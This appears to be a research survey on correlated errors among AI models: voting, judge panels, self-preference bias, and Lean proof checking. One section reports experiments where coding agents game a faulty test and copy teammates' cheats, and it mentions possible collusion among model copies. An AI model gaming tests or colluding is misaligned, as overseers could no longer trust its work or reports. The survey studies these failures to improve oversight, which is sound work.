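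On hard questions, taking a model's most common answer across many samples often lowers the chance of being right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 samples for each question. Compared with a single sample, this kind of voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. Strong agreement was a poor guide to correctness. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama, which is little better than guessing among four options.

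These were weak models that did not reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning on two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing its weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of maths problems, the probability rose from 30 to 49 percent. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which the model got fewer than half its samples right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On the same maths problems, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made by a single sample, whether or not the models reasoned.

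Repeated errors also occur in the strongest models and on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each question six times and calculated how often a model would fail one try, all of four tries, or at least one of four:

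| Model | Fails a single try | Fails all four tries | Fails at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2 percent | 2.1 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4 percent | 3.0 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6 percent | 4.7 percent | 8.5 percent |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2 percent | 14.6 percent | 39.1 percent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3 percent | 16.4 percent | 47.4 percent |

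The two weakest models in the table often got a question right on one try and wrong on another, so asking again would expose many of their errors. GPT-6.2 Astra made far fewer errors, but when it failed a question once, it nearly always failed again. A checker might still notice such an error if the wrong answers differed, but these scores do not record whether they did. The failure rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

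Rewording the question may be a better test than repeating it. The 544 questions form groups of four that require the same skill but differ in details like names, order or layout. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any failures had them all on one version. GPT-6.2 Astra answered every version correctly on all four tries in 92.4 percent of the groups, and the five best models averaged 85.8 percent.

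### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies can fail the same version of a question. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, and all 18 together got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries. They failed the other three versions a total of 11 times.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a much larger scale. In one collection of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random picks. In another collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different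 companies. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

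similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the questions. If they instead agree on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to their peers from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

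To show what such similarity does to a vote, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many such judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

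All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, and its best member was right on 71.8 percent. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

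The result looks somewhat worse than it would on clear-cut questions, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. By a similar calculation, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

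Two other studies used the same formula. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes groups of ten agents that all run the same model and forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 set-ups from several model families that check product information for online shops.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
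|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model, forecasting | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Nine models, comparing sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 set-ups, checking product information | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models reach their answers differently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the same outcome is subtracted from all three forecasts, the errors would be correlated even if the models had reached their forecasts in unrelated ways.

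### When a second opinion helps

Redundancy helps most with random errors. Sampling the same model again removes many of them, and adding a different model usually helps more than adding another copy. In *SynthAVE*, the errors of judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families, and the panel did better than every one of its members. Even a panel worth only 2.6 votes can therefore be useful. The gap was smaller in Kohli's tests, at 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies.

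A second model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these cases separately from the errors the second model corrects. On competition maths, letting another model overrule the majority vote could help a weaker model, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the stronger model alone.

People may be a more independent check than another model. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, people did worst on the maths and symbol-handling questions and best on pictures, while the models showed the opposite pattern. For example, people rarely miscounted objects but often slipped on logical deductions that models almost always got right. The scores for people and models covered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. That order suggests that a person looking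 at a picture would catch many of the errors that a second model would repeat.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also distort the scores a judge gives other models. Suppose a judge without an answer key answers 100 questions itself and marks another model right whenever their answers match. The judge gets 80 right and the other model gets 70 right. They both miss 15 of the same questions, so they are both right on 65. If they choose the same wrong option on nine of the 15 (60 percent), the judge marks 74 answers as correct, four more than it should. If they matched on only five, as expected by chance with three wrong options per question, the judge would give the correct score of 70.

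The error goes the other way when the judge is the weaker model. If the judge gets 70 right and the other model 80, with the same overlap, the judge again marks 74 answers as correct, which scores the better model six points too low. In real results, Kim and colleagues found that judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the scores of more accurate ones.

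Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 other models as correct or incorrect. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity of mistakes still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Leaving a judge's own model out of a ranking is therefore not enough to make the ranking fair.

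AI judges may also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of this bias. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style, and did not favour their own when they didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

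Both results make sense if judges respond to familiar wording as well as to labels. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to the probability the judge assigns to the text. Removing names leaves the wording in place, so it would not stop a judge from favouring its own style.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these calculations assume that the judges or agents work separately. If they can see each other's work, one agent's error can spread to the others, as happened when table-makers copied Vlacq's logarithms. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating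 agent broke the instructions by writing code specially to pass the faulty test.

When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models tested and in two models with public weights, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

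Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw them also cheated. In another, telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission and that they learn from the code itself how to pass a test that honest code fails. The second explanation would account for the agents who copied rejected cheats.

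Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours without any labels, and set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but stayed at 12 percent if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they do not show how often cheating would start in ordinary use.

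An operator who wants agents to check each other should have each one finish its work before it sees the others' results or the reviewer's verdict. Researchers study whether copies of a model might deliberately act together. If they did, their agreement would not be evidence that their answers are correct.

### A proof checker in place of a second opinion

Checking answers with a different kind of program avoids many of these problems. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a mathematical statement and its proof. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on how convincing or familiar the proof sounds, and there is no reason to expect the kernel to share an AI model's mistakes.

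On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. The proof came without a paper, only as Lean code (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The code ran to 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) confirmed that the proof was correct. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

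The verification combined several of the methods in this report. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines and got the same proof file. Experts had examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that the file proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the file. These checkers could in theory have shared a mistake about the rules of logic, but two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

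Proof software can still have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described one that made Lean appear to accept a nonsensical proof. Lean had two versions of an operation that cuts a piece out of a text: a logical definition and a faster compiled program. If the piece started at an impossibly distant position, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole original. A proof could use both results to show that an empty text was not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

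The false proof relied on an extra assumption, that the compiler's results are correct, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists a proof's assumptions on request, and this one was on the list. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof should therefore check its assumptions and run other checkers, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann hypothesis.

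A valid proof may also prove a formal statement that isn't what people meant. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a sorting program works, but states only that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept the proof. The developer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Experts had checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. New statements need the same care, and AI systems now write many of them. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI translations of ordinary mathematics into Lean keep their meaning. It counts a translation as faithful only if Lean accepts it and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agree that it matches the original. Shared errors are again a problem here, because both judges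 might misread a statement in the same way.

A correct proof can also be hard to understand. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians expect to need years to extract its ideas. Most of the answers people want from AI cannot be checked with a proof checker, because nobody has a formal statement of what makes a summary fair or medical advice suitable for a particular patient. Checking those answers still depends on people, evidence from the world, or other models that may make the same mistake.
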